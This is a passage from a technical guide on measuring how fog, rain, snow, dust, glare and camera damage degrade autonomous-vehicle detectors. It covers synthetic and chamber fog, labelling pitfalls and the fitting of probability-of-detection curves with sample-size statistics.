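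Droplet size has little influence on how much light gets through fog. In *Light Transmission in Fog*, Cerema measured the same extinction for both fogs at every wavelength from 350 to 1000 nanometres, which covers cameras and 905-nanometre lidars. Above 1000 nanometres, and at visibilities over 40 metres, extinction was around 10% lower in the radiation fog. For a 1550-nanometre lidar, that could raise a 5% return to about 7%.

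Backscatter, the reflected light that causes false points in front of the car, is harder to predict. One common simulation method estimates it from visibility (V) alone, as 0.046/V. In *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection*, Shinde, Sharma and colleagues (2024) calculated it from droplet sizes instead. For a fog with an extinction coefficient of 0.029 per metre, they obtained a backscatter coefficient of 0.0202, about 18 times the 0.0011 they got from the formula.

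They then added both versions of the fog to KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, and trained a lidar detector on each. Average precision over all classes was 90.8 with the formula and 88.1 with the droplet sizes on the easiest objects, and 81.9 and 80.7 on the hardest. The scores for cars hardly fell, but the score for easy cyclists fell from 91.2 to 86.5.

This is weaker evidence about droplet size than the paper's title suggests, because the experiment compares two calculations for one fog rather than two fogs. The calculations also use different visibilities. Shinde and colleagues put 40 metres into the formula, whereas an extinction coefficient of 0.029 corresponds to about 103 metres. They also compared two droplet distributions in moderate fog, but those fogs had visibilities of about 160 and 114 metres, so the lower scores in the second could simply reflect thicker fog.

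Bijelic and colleagues had already made the more direct comparison in 2019, using real fog of both kinds at equal visibility. At a visibility of about 13 metres, all four lidars did worse in the small droplets. In thinner fog, they did equally well or slightly better in the small droplets. The differences were minor enough that the researchers used only advection fog for the rest of their measurements. They compared the point clouds by eye and did not run a detector.

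The similarity may be partly due to the chamber. Bijelic and colleagues used Cerema's facility, and Cerema later measured similar droplet sizes in the two fogs there whenever visibility was below 40 metres. Much of the comparison took place in fog that dense, so it may have been a weak test of the effect of droplet size.

More recent work describes droplets better but does not repeat that comparison. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Observational analysis of mode-dependent fog droplet size distribution evolution*, fitted curves to droplet sizes in natural fog. Values calculated from these curves, including how much light the fog blocks, were off by up to 90%, and a fit in three segments brought the error within 20%. A simulation that starts from a textbook droplet distribution could therefore get the fog's density badly wrong, so its visibility needs checking against a measurement.

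Visibility remains the best axis for fog, but testers should record the droplet properties alongside a lidar curve. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025), which also reviews lidar in bad weather, lists the relevant properties as liquid water content, droplet sizes and the number of droplets per unit volume. Repeating the test at a few visibilities with a different droplet distribution would show how far the curve moves. If the model misses 20% of vans in one fog and 26% in another at the same visibility, the tester should report the range.

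### Rain, snow, dust, glare and dirt

Other conditions fit a single scale less well.

| Condition | Quantity to record | Instrument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain rate in mm per hour, and drop sizes | Rain gauge and drop-size sensor | The same rate can come from a few large drops or many small ones |
| Falling snow | Visibility, and snowfall rate | Visibility sensor and snow gauge | Flakes vary in size and wetness |
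| Airborne dust | Share of light lost between sensor and object | Transmissometer across the cloud | Clouds are small and uneven |
| Sun glare | Angle between sun and camera axis, and brightness | Solar tables and light meter | The effect depends on the lens and windscreen |
| Dirt on the lens | Share of the lens covered, and how much light the dirt blocks | Photograph of the lens and light meter | The position of the dirt matters, and weather records do not include it |

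Rain rate is easy to find in weather records, but it does not determine how much light the rain removes. A drop much larger than the wavelength removes about twice the light that falls on its cross-section. If all the drops have diameter D and fall at speed v, the number of drops cancels out and the extinction coefficient depends on the rain rate r as follows:

$$\beta = \frac{3r}{Dv}$$

A rain gauge reading of 10 millimetres per hour can correspond to different visibilities, depending on drop size. Visibility is about 1.4 kilometres with drops 1 millimetre across, which fall at about 4 metres per second, and about 4.7 kilometres with drops 2 millimetres across, which fall at about 6.5 metres per second.

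Even in the finer rain, a camera keeps 90% of the contrast at 50 metres. Much of the trouble in rain must therefore come from drops on the windscreen, spray from other vehicles and reflections on the wet road. Rain rate predicts these only loosely, because they also depend on the wipers, the traffic and the road surface.

A similar problem appears in lidar tests. *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars* (2021) compared several types of lidar in a climate chamber and found that heavier artificial rain did not always degrade the data more, and that results differed between sensors. Nozzles may produce different drop sizes at different rates, so natural rain might behave more regularly. Testers should not assume that a higher rain rate is a harder test for a given sensor until someone has checked.

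Rain also removes radar's advantage. Raindrops are millimetres across, close to the radar's 4-millimetre wavelength, and scatter its signal much more than fog does. A flat radar curve in fog is therefore no evidence of how radar will perform in heavy rain.

For snow, visibility is a better main axis than snowfall rate. Gauges usually report snowfall as the depth of water it would melt to, and a dry, fluffy flake blocks far more light than a wet one with the same amount of water. But visibility doesn't account for flake size. A large flake close to the lidar can produce its own point, while many small ones weaken the whole return. TechWorks, a British industry association, reports in *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* that returns in snow were weaker and varied less in strength, which it warns could make dark objects harder to detect and objects in general harder to classify.

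Testers can use the same formulas for dust as for fog, provided they measure the total loss of light along the line from sensor to object. This total is the sum of the extinction coefficient over each metre of the path. In earlier field recordings that Bijelic and colleagues describe, laser sensors detected the dust itself, and the cloud hid obstacles behind it. A cloud 5 metres thick with an extinction coefficient of 0.6 per metre lets through 5% of the light, the same as 50 metres of dense fog, but a visibility sensor beside the road might report clear air at that moment.

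Describing glare takes at least two numbers, such as the sun's angle and its brightness. The date, time and location give the sun's position, so a maker can calculate how often a road faces a low sun. But thin cloud can dim the sun at the same angle, and scratches on a windscreen can spread its light across the picture. The tester could fix the brightness and plot errors against the sun's angle, then repeat the test at other brightness levels. Each curve would apply only to the camera and windscreen tested.

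Dirt causes a similar difficulty, because a patch covering 5% of the lens may do no harm if it blocks the sky but hide the van completely if it blocks the lane ahead. A tester who plots errors against the share of the lens covered should try many positions at each step and report the spread as well as the average. The maker would also have to inspect cars in use to learn how dirty their lenses get.

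### Why benchmark severity levels are not a substitute

Image benchmarks already cover many of these conditions, but they number the severity levels from 1 to 5. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss et al., 2026) examines how strong those levels actually are. It covers 59 kinds of degradation from three collections: ImageNet-C and its extensions, a set for studying how people judge picture quality, and a set that imitates failures of real cameras.

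They classify each degradation by cause and by effect. The cause is the stage where the damage arises: the environment, the lens and sensor, the image processing, or the transfer of data. The effect is what the damage looks like, such as noise, blur or obstruction. Combining the two gives twelve groups. The cause matters when choosing a scale because degradations that look similar can need different instruments to measure them. Fog and a faulty contrast setting can both wash out an image, but a visibility sensor can measure only the fog.

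Becker and colleagues then compared the degraded photographs with the clean originals. One measure, PSNR, expresses the squared difference between pixels in decibels. Lower values mean more damage, and a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. Another, LPIPS, compares a neural network's representations of the two pictures, and higher values mean more damage.

| Degradation | PSNR at levels 1 / 3 / 5 | LPIPS at levels 1 / 3 / 5 |
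|---|---|---|
| Fog (ImageNet-C) | 13.9 / 12.3 / 11.8 | 0.21 / 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Fog (camera failures) | 13.0 / 10.1 / 10.7 | 0.16 / 0.48 / 0.69 |
| Spatter (ImageNet-C) | 38.7 / 22.5 / 16.9 | 0.03 / 0.26 / 0.39 |
| Lens obstruction (camera failures) | 15.9 / 15.2 / 15.4 | 0.12 / 0.22 / 0.23 |

Level 1 spatter is almost invisible, while level 1 fog changes the image drastically. From level 1 to level 5, the squared error grows about 150-fold for spatter and only 1.6-fold for ImageNet-C fog. Lens obstruction hardly changes after level 3. In the second fog, level 5 is milder than level 3 when measured by PSNR but much worse when measured by LPIPS.

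A few entries look more like software faults than real differences in severity. JPEG compression at level 1 has a PSNR of 28.1 decibels in the ImageNet-C collection but 4.9 in the picture-quality collection, which would mean an almost unrecognisable image. Five other distortions in the picture-quality collection show no measurable change in PSNR at any level, so a detector would appear perfectly robust to them.

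Becker and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv10-m on 5,000 photographs with each degradation at each level, and repeated the test with three other detectors. The damage done by the same level could vary widely between collections. ImageNet-C's degradations generally hurt detection more than those from the picture-quality collection. The simulated camera failures sometimes caused sudden collapses in detection that did not occur with the other collections.

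Replacing the levels with PSNR or a similar measure would not give testers a better scale. Becker and colleagues present their measurements as descriptions of the pictures, not predictions of how hard detection will be, and in *FogDrive* a higher PSNR did not bring better detection. *FogDrive* removed light fog from images before running a detector. A trained neural network restored the images to a PSNR of 26.4 decibels and a simple method from 2009 reached only 13.0, but the detector scored slightly higher on the older method's images, at 62.7 mAP against 60.9. PSNR and similar measures also require a clean copy of the same picture, which a car in real fog does not have.

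A tester cannot convert ImageNet-C's fog levels into metres of visibility. The software adds a cloud-like pattern to a photograph without using the distance to each object, so a van at 20 metres may lose as much contrast as one at 80 metres. In real fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the nearer van would keep 55% of its contrast and the farther one 9%.

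## Producing sensor data at a known severity

To get camera images and lidar points of a van in fog with 100 metres' visibility, a tester can calculate the fog and add it to recordings made in clear weather, simulate the whole scene, make artificial fog in a chamber or on a track, or wait for fog on a road and measure it. Calculated fog is inexpensive and gives full control over the visibility, but any mistake in the calculation will also affect the test. Road fog is real, but the tester cannot choose its density or record the same traffic without it.

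### Adding fog to clear recordings

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* introduces Clear2Fog, a program that adds fog of a chosen visibility to clear camera images and lidar recordings. It treats a camera image as follows:

1. Estimate the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Clear2Fog does this with Depth Pro, a neural network that estimates distance from a single image.
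2. Divide 3 by the chosen visibility to get the extinction coefficient. For 100 metres, it is 0.03 per metre.
3. Multiply each pixel's brightness by the share of light that survives over its distance, which is 22% at 50 metres.
4. Make up the other 78% with the brightness of the fog. Clear2Fog takes this from pixels more than 1,000 metres away, which are usually sky. It then makes the colour a neutral grey and keeps its brightness within a range based on more than 2,000 real foggy photographs.
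5. Copy the labels from the clear image, because the van is still in the same place.

The program applies the same visibility to the lidar points. For each point, it compares the object's weakened return with the strongest return the droplets would produce. If the object's return is stronger, the point stays where it was. Otherwise, the program replaces it with a false point closer to the car.

This method can only change points that exist in the clear recording. A pulse that hit nothing within range left no point to move, yet such pulses cause many of the false points in real fog. Synthetic fog may therefore contain too few false points in front of the car, which would make a test undercount false detections. Testers can check for this by comparing the number of points in the air above an empty road in synthetic and real fog of the same visibility.

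Synthetic fog also leaves too little noise in camera images. A clear photograph already contains noise from the camera, and step 3 shrinks that noise along with the contrast. Suppose the van and the road differ by 40 brightness levels in clear air and the noise is about 2 levels. In synthetic fog, the difference falls to 9 and the noise to about 0.4, so the van stands out from the noise as well as before. In real fog, the camera adds its noise after the light has passed through the fog, so the difference also falls to 9 but the noise stays at about 2.

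Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024) observed in *SynFog* that noise in real photographs became more visible as the fog thickened. They trained a fog-removal network on simulated images with and without camera noise, then ran a detector on real foggy photographs that the network had cleaned. On one dataset, the detector scored 71.5 mAP when the training images included noise and 69.5 when they did not. On another, it scored 55.5 with noise and 54.7 without. Testers can reproduce this effect more closely by adding realistic camera noise after the fog.

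The main drawback of this route is the computing time. Depth Pro took 1.1 seconds per image on one graphics card, so processing the 270,000 images in Clear2Fog's training set would take about three and a half days.

### How wrong distances change the visibility

Because only the product of the extinction coefficient and the distance matters, a van that the program places too close gets too little fog, just as if the visibility had been better. The visibility that applies to the van is

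$$V_{\text{actual}} = V_{\text{chosen}} \times \frac{\text{true distance}}{\text{estimated distance}}$$

If the tester chooses a visibility of 100 metres, but the program places a van at 40 metres when it is actually 50 metres away, the van will look as it would at a visibility of 125 metres. If the program places the van at 62.5 metres, it will look as it would at a visibility of 80 metres. One picture can contain both errors, so "100 metres" may not describe the fog on any of its vehicles. Over many pictures, these errors can make a sudden drop in performance look gradual.

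Such errors are common. When the researchers compared Depth Pro with lidar measurements from KITTI, about 81% of its estimates were within 25% of the true distance. For Marigold-DC, a method that fills in the gaps between lidar points, the figure was 97%. They still chose Depth Pro, partly because it was 23 times faster and partly because Marigold-DC placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away in one example. At a visibility of 100 metres, a sky placed at that distance would keep 22% to 30% of its original colour, whereas real fog would hide it completely.

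A van with slightly too little fog is harder to notice than a blue sky above a foggy road. The tester often has a measured distance to each labelled vehicle, from lidar or its 3D box. Putting that distance into the formula above gives the visibility actually applied to the vehicle, and the tester can then correct the estimated distance or exclude the vehicle. Windows and fine detail need a separate check because Depth Pro sometimes makes local errors on transparent surfaces and intricate shapes.

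### Realism, image quality and detection

Twenty-two people judged Clear2Fog's foggy images more realistic than those from Multifog KITTI, an earlier synthetic dataset, in 93% of 440 comparisons. Each person compared 20 pairs, and both images in a pair had the same visibility, between 20 and 80 metres.

Detector scores did not match this preference. The researchers trained detectors on synthetic fog, fine-tuned them on real foggy photographs and tested them on other real ones. The average score was 27.2 mAP with Clear2Fog images at mixed visibilities, 27.9 with Multifog KITTI and 25.5 with real photographs alone. Scores with synthetic fog varied by more than a point between training runs, so neither synthetic dataset was clearly better than the other.

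This experiment does not show whether more accurate distances help, because the researchers used Depth Pro to estimate distances for both kinds of fog. The two kinds differed mainly in colour and brightness. People notice a blue or green tint at once, but it hardly affects the contrast between a van and the road beside it.

Image-quality scores are not a reliable guide either. In *FogDrive*'s fog-removal experiment, detection did not improve with higher PSNR or with higher SSIM, which measures similarity in local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. In light fog, the simple method from 2009 lowered the images' SSIM from 0.746 to 0.648 but still helped the detector, because it strengthens contrast. Although the experiment tested fog removal, it is a reason not to approve synthetic fog just because it has a high PSNR or SSIM.

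### Simulating the whole scene

A simulator provides the exact distance to every surface, which removes the depth errors described above. FogDrive used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to record 666 scenes of 20 seconds each in six virtual towns. It then added fog at three visibilities, from about 165 down to 50 metres, and kept the traffic and labels identical in all four versions of each scene.

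The fog comes from the same formulas as before, so its other weaknesses remain, including the assumption of even daylight. Half the scenes are at night, so testers should plot the day and night scenes separately and treat the night curve with caution. FogDrive also has no labelled pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

Training and testing on the same simulated fog can make a model look better than it is. A detector trained on FogDrive's moderate fog scored 71.6 mAP in that fog, while one trained on clear images scored 69.2 in clear air. FogDrive attributes this to fog hiding distracting background detail, but the detector may also have learned the peculiarities of the simulated fog. Clear2Fog offers some support for this, because detectors trained only on its synthetic fog did no better in real fog than detectors trained on clear images. A tester should find out which fog program the developers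 used for training and test with a different one.

Xie and colleagues built more realistic fog for SynFog with path tracing, which follows simulated light as it bounces between surfaces and droplets, so street lamps and headlights light the fog from their actual positions. They also simulated the camera's lens, sensor noise and image processing. They produced 500 scenes, with and without artificial lights, at visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres. The dataset is small because path tracing is slow.

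The extra realism of path-traced fog helped on one of two real datasets. Xie and colleagues made a second version of SynFog with the simple fog formula and trained a fog-removal network on each version. A detector scored 69.7 mAP on Foggy Zurich photographs cleaned by the network trained on path-traced fog, and 59.7 on the same photographs cleaned by the network trained on simple fog. On Seeing Through Fog, which also contains real recordings, the detector scored 55.3 with both networks.

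Path tracing can also simulate patchy fog for lidar. *Fog-FWL* includes simulated scenes in which a plume of fog drifts in front of parked vehicles, so some pulses lose more light than others. The program adjusts the plume's density until the vehicles' returns fall to about 80%, 50% or 25% of their clear-air strength. This gives a known severity without assuming that the fog is uniform.

### Labelling foggy data

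Labels from a clear version of the scene are usually better than labels made in fog. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* cites the difficulty of reliably labelling real fog for 3D detection as a reason for using synthetic fog. A person labelling a foggy picture could easily miss the same faint van as the detector, and the test would then count the detector's empty output as correct.

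Labels made in clear air include vehicles that are almost invisible in fog. At a visibility of 50 metres, a van 80 metres away keeps less than 1% of its contrast. The tester should still count it, because it is in the road and a warning about poor visibility would be useful. Reporting results separately for near and far vehicles will show how many misses were practically unavoidable for a camera.

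Even simulated scenes can have wrong labels. FogDrive labels a vehicle only if it is within 100 metres and a simulated lidar returns at least five points from it. The researchers checked this rule on 8,096 images against a separate simulator output that gives the correct class of every pixel.

| Distance to vehicle | Share of vehicles with a label |
|---|---|
| Under 20 m | 99.9% |
| 20 to 40 m | 99.3% |
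| 40 to 70 m | 91.4% |
| 70 to 100 m | 72.0% |

If a detector finds one of the unlabelled vehicles, the test records a false detection. Conversely, 765 of the 13,319 boxes contained almost no vehicle pixels, mostly because the lidar had registered a vehicle behind a fence, wall or overpass that blocked the camera's view. The test would record a miss for each of these boxes in every version of the scene. To measure the effect of fog alone, the tester can count only vehicles that the model finds in clear air, which removes most of these boxes.

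Parked cars caused another problem because CARLA treats them as scenery and gives them no vehicle labels. FogDrive removed them. Anyone building a similar test should check for objects that the camera records but the simulator doesn't label.

### Fog chambers and fog machines

Xie and colleagues checked their simulation against real fog in a glass box 1.5 metres long. They put a colour chart and lamps inside, darkened the box and filled it with water mist. As the mist cleared, they photographed the chart every second and used a laser to measure how much light came through. They then simulated the same box at each measured density. The colours in the path-traced images followed the same trends as those in the photographs, but the colours produced by the simple formula did not.

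The result supports using path tracing for fog lit by nearby lamps, where the simple formula is weakest. It is not evidence about daylight fog, and the researchers compared colours in the box but did not compare detections.

Larger chambers can hold cars and full-size mannequins. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) compared cameras in Cerema's chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, which was then 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2 metres high. The chamber could produce fog with an average droplet diameter of 2 or 6 micrometres, and it measured visibility continuously. The researchers tested the cameras in both fogs at visibilities of 10 to 20, 20 to 30, 30 to 40 and 50 to 60 metres.

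The researchers also placed panels in the fog that reflected 5%, 50% and 90% of the light. As the fog thickened, the darkest panel became brighter and the brightest became darker, as the fog formula predicts. The two droplet sizes had similar effects on the camera, within measurement error. When they added an oncoming car with its headlights on, the camera could not pick out objects near the car even at a visibility of 50 to 60 metres. Testers working at night should therefore record the position and brightness of the lights as well as the visibility.

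The chamber's length limits what it can test. To reproduce the contrast of a van 60 metres away at a visibility of 100 metres, the tester has to place the van 30 metres away and reduce the visibility to 50 metres. But the nearer van looks larger and is easier to detect. Each scene also takes time to set up, so testers cover far fewer scenes in a chamber than in simulation.

The fog may also be uneven, which can make repeated runs at the same visibility give different results. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, a later study of Cerema's chamber, uses a pedestrian detector to examine repeatability in the chamber and its digital copy. The paper notes that certification tests require measurements of repeatability and uncertainty. Cerema has since built a larger facility, PAVIN Extreme Weather, designed for stable temperatures and uniform lighting, and scheduled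 its inauguration for October 2024.

PRISSMA, a French research project, lists other adverse-weather facilities in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. One is the Virginia Smart Roads, where researchers have recorded sensor data in artificial rain. On a rain track, the tester can control the rain rate but still has to measure the drop sizes.

A fog machine outdoors is a simpler option. Fog-FWL placed a lidar 10 to 20 metres from one to three vehicles in a car park, recorded about 100 frames in clear air, and then blew fog between the lidar and the vehicles. The clear frames gave the true distance for each pulse, so the researchers could label a vehicle's return even when the fog had made it too weak to detect. They collected 7,527 foggy frames from only eight scenes.

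They graded each recording by the typical ratio of the vehicles' return strength with fog to their return strength without it. A ratio of at least 0.70 counted as easy, 0.40 to 0.70 as moderate and less than 0.40 as hard. In the moderate recordings, the vehicle's return was among the three strongest peaks for 65.8% of the pulses aimed at a vehicle, compared with only 34.9% in the hard ones. A lidar that reports only the three strongest peaks would therefore have lost about two thirds of these returns in the hard recordings.

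The ratio can be converted into an equivalent visibility. If the measured strength is proportional to the light received, a ratio of 0.40 for a van 15 metres away corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres in uniform fog. This visibility applies only to the path between the lidar and that van, because the fog was patchy. Fog from a stage machine may also have different droplets from natural fog, which could change the number of false points.

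### Recording fog on the road

Road recordings include effects that other methods often leave out, such as droplets on the windscreen and wet road surfaces. The tester can measure the visibility but cannot control it, and fog often coincides with changes in light or traffic. According to *FogDrive*, neither Seeing Through Fog (about 10,000 kilometres of driving) nor ACDC (about 1,000 foggy images with matching clear views) has calibrated visibility levels.

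A new recording campaign should therefore include a visibility meter. Cerema has portable instruments that can measure fog at natural sites. A meter samples only the air around it, so its reading may be wrong for a van on the far side of a fog bank. The lidar can reveal this error if there is a road sign at a known distance. At a visibility of 100 metres, the return from a sign 50 metres away should fall to about 5% of its clear-air strength. If it falls only to 17%, the average visibility along that path is closer to 165 metres.

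The tester also needs a clear version of the scene. To get one, the tester can park the test car and the van, start recording in fog and continue until it lifts. This is better than driving the same route on another day, when the traffic will be different. The daylight will change during the recording, so the tester should repeat it on several mornings. The main drawback is having to wait for suitable fog.

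### Simulating cracked glass

Testers can also simulate damage to the camera itself. *Generating camera failures as a class of physics-based adversarial examples* (Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari, 2024) simulates how glass breaks on impact. The program covers the glass with a mesh of triangles and applies a force at a random point and angle. The crack spreads along the edges under the greatest stress. The researchers laid the resulting patterns over clear photographs, kept the original labels and ran a detector on objects behind the cracks.

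On KITTI images, simulated cracks lowered average precision for cars from 59.0 to 57.7, while patterns taken from pictures of real broken glass lowered it to 50.7. For pedestrians, the real patterns raised the score from 25.6 to 69.7, an implausible effect of broken glass. A likely reason is that the scores covered only objects behind the cracks, so they may have come from different groups of pedestrians. Testing the same pedestrians with and without a crack would avoid this problem.

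The researchers varied the cracks at random and reported averages, so their results do not form a degradation curve. A tester could produce one by measuring the share of each object that the cracks cover and plotting errors against that share.

*Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (2026), the published version of the study, adds two experiments with real broken glass. It also reports that the study's crack patterns did not significantly change the images' overall statistics, even though broken glass caused detectors to fail. A monitor that relies on such statistics might therefore give no warning.

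### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| At what visibility does the model start to miss vehicles? | Synthetic fog on clear recordings from the car's own sensors | Distance to each vehicle, and camera noise |
| How does fog affect rare or dangerous traffic situations? | Fully simulated scenes | Missing labels, and whether the model trained on the same simulated fog |
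| How do headlights and street lamps affect a camera in fog? | Path-traced scenes, followed by a chamber test | Position and brightness of the lights |
| Does a lidar respond to real droplets as the simulation predicts? | Fog chamber | Droplet sizes, and agreement between repeated runs |
| How does patchy fog affect a lidar? | Fog machine outdoors | Light lost on the way to each vehicle |
| How does heavy rain affect the sensors? | Rain track | Rain rate and drop sizes |
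| What happens when the glass in front of a camera cracks? | Real cracked glass, with simulated cracks for variety | Same objects with and without the crack |
| Does the degradation curve hold on public roads? | Road recordings with a visibility meter | Uneven fog, changing light and differences in traffic |

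## Measuring the degradation curve

Once the tester has the same scenes in clear air and at several known visibilities, they can run the perception model on all of them and count the objects it finds at each visibility. Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks do much the same with crack length in place of visibility, and call the result a probability-of-detection curve. Most of their method also applies to fog, and their usual reference for the statistics is the US Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009).

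### Deciding what counts as a failure

Testers have to set the rules before they see the results, because afterwards they could make the curve look better by changing the rules. One rule sets which objects count and at what distance. For example, a hypothetical detector might have to find stopped vans 40 to 60 metres ahead.

Another rule sets how closely the model's box must match the labelled one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and testers commonly count the van as found if the IoU is at least 0.5. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width to one side scores exactly 0.5, so a van 2 metres wide could appear almost 70 centimetres from its true position and still count as found. A limit of 0.75 reduces that error to about 30 centimetres. A tester who wants to know whether the van is straddling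 the lane marking needs the stricter limit.

The confidence threshold should be the one the car uses. The tester also has to decide whether one missed frame is a failure, since a car can miss a van in a few frames and still brake in time. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) links the rule to braking by requiring the models' average score for an object to reach 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance, 25.55 metres. In one scene with a stop sign, the average was still practically zero at that distance.

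### Using the same scenes and placing the levels

In a paired design, the tester uses the same vans at each visibility. Suppose the detector finds 89% of 200 vans at a visibility of 100 metres and 71% at 75 metres. With a different set of 200 vans at each visibility, the 18-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. With the same vans at both, the margin is about 5 points, provided that every van missed in the thinner fog is also missed in the thicker fog.

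Pairing also shows how often that condition fails. The standards body ASTM warns crack inspectors that detecting a flaw of one size does not guarantee finding a larger one. Similarly, a detector may find a van when visibility is 60 metres and miss it at 75. If this happens often, the model is close to its threshold for many vans, and small changes in the image determine whether it detects them.

A pilot shows where to put the levels. The tester might run 20 or 30 scenes at visibilities of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 metres, and then add levels where detection falls fastest. Suppose these are the invented detector's true chances of finding a van:

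| Visibility | Chance of detection | Information about the midpoint, compared with 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 6% | 0.22 |
| 50 m | 33% | 0.88 |
| 60 m | 50% | 1.00 |
| 75 m | 71% | 0.82 |
| 100 m | 89% | 0.41 |
| 200 m | 99% | 0.03 |

The last column is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of detection. When the detector finds almost every van, one more success adds little information about where it starts to fail. One van at 60 metres' visibility provides as much information about the midpoint as 31 vans at 200 metres. Most visibility levels should therefore lie between 40 and 110 metres, with one in thick fog and one in nearly clear air to establish the ends of the curve.

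Equal steps in the extinction coefficient put too many levels in thick fog. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) added fog to Waymo driving images, using the distance to the scene, at coefficients of 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12 per metre. The corresponding visibilities are about 100, 50, 33 and 25 metres. The invented detector would find 89%, 33%, 9% and 3% of the vans at these levels, so the last two would add little to the curve. Level names also differ between studies. The 100-metre level is "light fog" in this study, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj called the same visibility heavy fog.

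### Fitting the curve

The detector's results at each level will scatter around its true chances. A fitted curve smooths out the scatter and gives values between the levels. For yes-or-no results the usual choice is a logistic curve, which *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) fitted to the hits and misses of an AI crack detector. With visibility V in place of crack length, the curve is

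$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s\,(\ln V - \ln V_{50}) \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{1+(V_{50}/V)^{s}}$$

Here V₅₀ is the visibility at which the detector finds half the vans, and s is the slope. Software finds the pair of values that makes the observed hits and misses most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

The invented detector has a midpoint of 60 metres and a slope of 4. At 100 metres, (60/100)⁴ is 0.13, so p is 1/1.13, or 89%. To find the visibility at which it detects 90% of the vans, the tester solves the formula for V:

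$$V_{90} = 60 \times 9^{1/4} \approx 104 \text{ m}$$

The steel-bridge study used either crack length or its logarithm, whichever fitted better, and a tester can do the same with visibility. On a logarithmic scale, each halving of visibility is an equal step. The choice between visibility and the extinction coefficient also doesn't matter on this scale, because their curves are mirror images.

This formula assumes that the detector finds every van in perfectly clear air and none in the thickest fog, but real detectors miss some objects in any weather. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024) uses a more general curve with a separate floor and ceiling, and *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) fits a similar one to eight image classifiers. With a ceiling of 92%, the invented detector would find 90% of the vans only at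 a visibility of 155 metres, not 104. Testers should therefore say whether a threshold refers to all vans or only to those the detector finds in clear air.

The floor represents boxes that land on a van by chance. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) notes that curves in the inspection literature typically start at zero and so leave out false detections. A detector that scatters boxes over a grey picture will hit some vans, so the tester should plot false boxes per frame beside the detection curve.

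### How many scenes are enough

The number of objects needed depends on the precision the tester wants. To estimate a detection rate p to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.05^2}$$

independent objects. At a rate of 50%, this gives about 384.

Results from nearby video frames are correlated. If the detector misses a dark van in one frame, it will probably miss the same van a tenth of a second later. Suppose each scene has 20 frames with one van in each, and the correlation between results in the same scene is 0.5. The required number of frames then grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5, or 10.5, to about 4,000 frames from about 200 scenes.

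Adding more frames from those scenes would hardly help. At this correlation, 20 frames of one van give as much information as 1.9 independent vans, and even an endless recording would give only as much as 2. With 5 frames per scene, the tester would need about 230 scenes but only 1,150 frames, which saves a lot of computing if adding fog takes a second per image.

Inspection guidance recommends fewer cases. Annis's *Influence of sample characteristics on probability of detection curves* reports that the military handbook recommends at least 60 targets for yes-or-no results. At a single visibility, 60 independent vans would give a margin of about 13 percentage points around a rate of 50%. A fitted curve is more precise because it combines data from all the levels, but 60 is still a minimum. NASA cites only 29 flaws for demonstrating detection at a single flaw size, because an inspector with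 a true detection rate of 90% would find 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. That test covers one point on the scale and doesn't show the shape of the curve.

Resampling by scene gives an interval that allows for the correlation between frames. If the test has 200 scenes, the procedure is:

1. Draw 200 scenes at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
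2. For each scene drawn, keep all its frames at all visibilities together.
3. Fit the curve again and note the visibility at which detection reaches 90%.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the answers.

For the invented detector, the range might be 97 to 112 metres around the estimate of 104. Drawing single frames instead of scenes would make the range look about three times too narrow. Crack inspectors often report only the unfavourable end, a 95% upper bound on the crack size they detect 90% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) describes this bound as a common measure of an inspection's capability. The corresponding figure here would be about 111 metres. A tester can treat the warning rate the same way if the warnings come from the same runs.

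### Ten levels of fog in a drone test

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* tested drone detection in video from a camera on the ground, using a paired design with more fog levels than most fog studies. The researchers trained one copy of the YOLOv5m detector on clear images only and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy images, repeating the training three times for each. They ran both on 91 test videos in clear air and at ten levels of synthetic fog.

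The table gives the averages. mAP is the stricter version, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 100. Recall is the share of drones found.

| Fog value (β) | Clear-trained: mAP | Clear-trained: recall | Fog-trained: mAP | Fog-trained: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 56.7 | 91.9% | 51.5 | 89.6% |
| 0.05 | 37.3 | 74.5% | 49.6 | 86.2% |
| 0.06 | 27.8 | 58.0% | 48.2 | 84.4% |
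| 0.07 | 18.8 | 38.2% | 46.3 | 81.6% |
| 0.08 | 12.2 | 36.2% | 43.7 | 79.0% |
| 0.09 | 8.8 | 18.7% | 40.8 | 76.0% |
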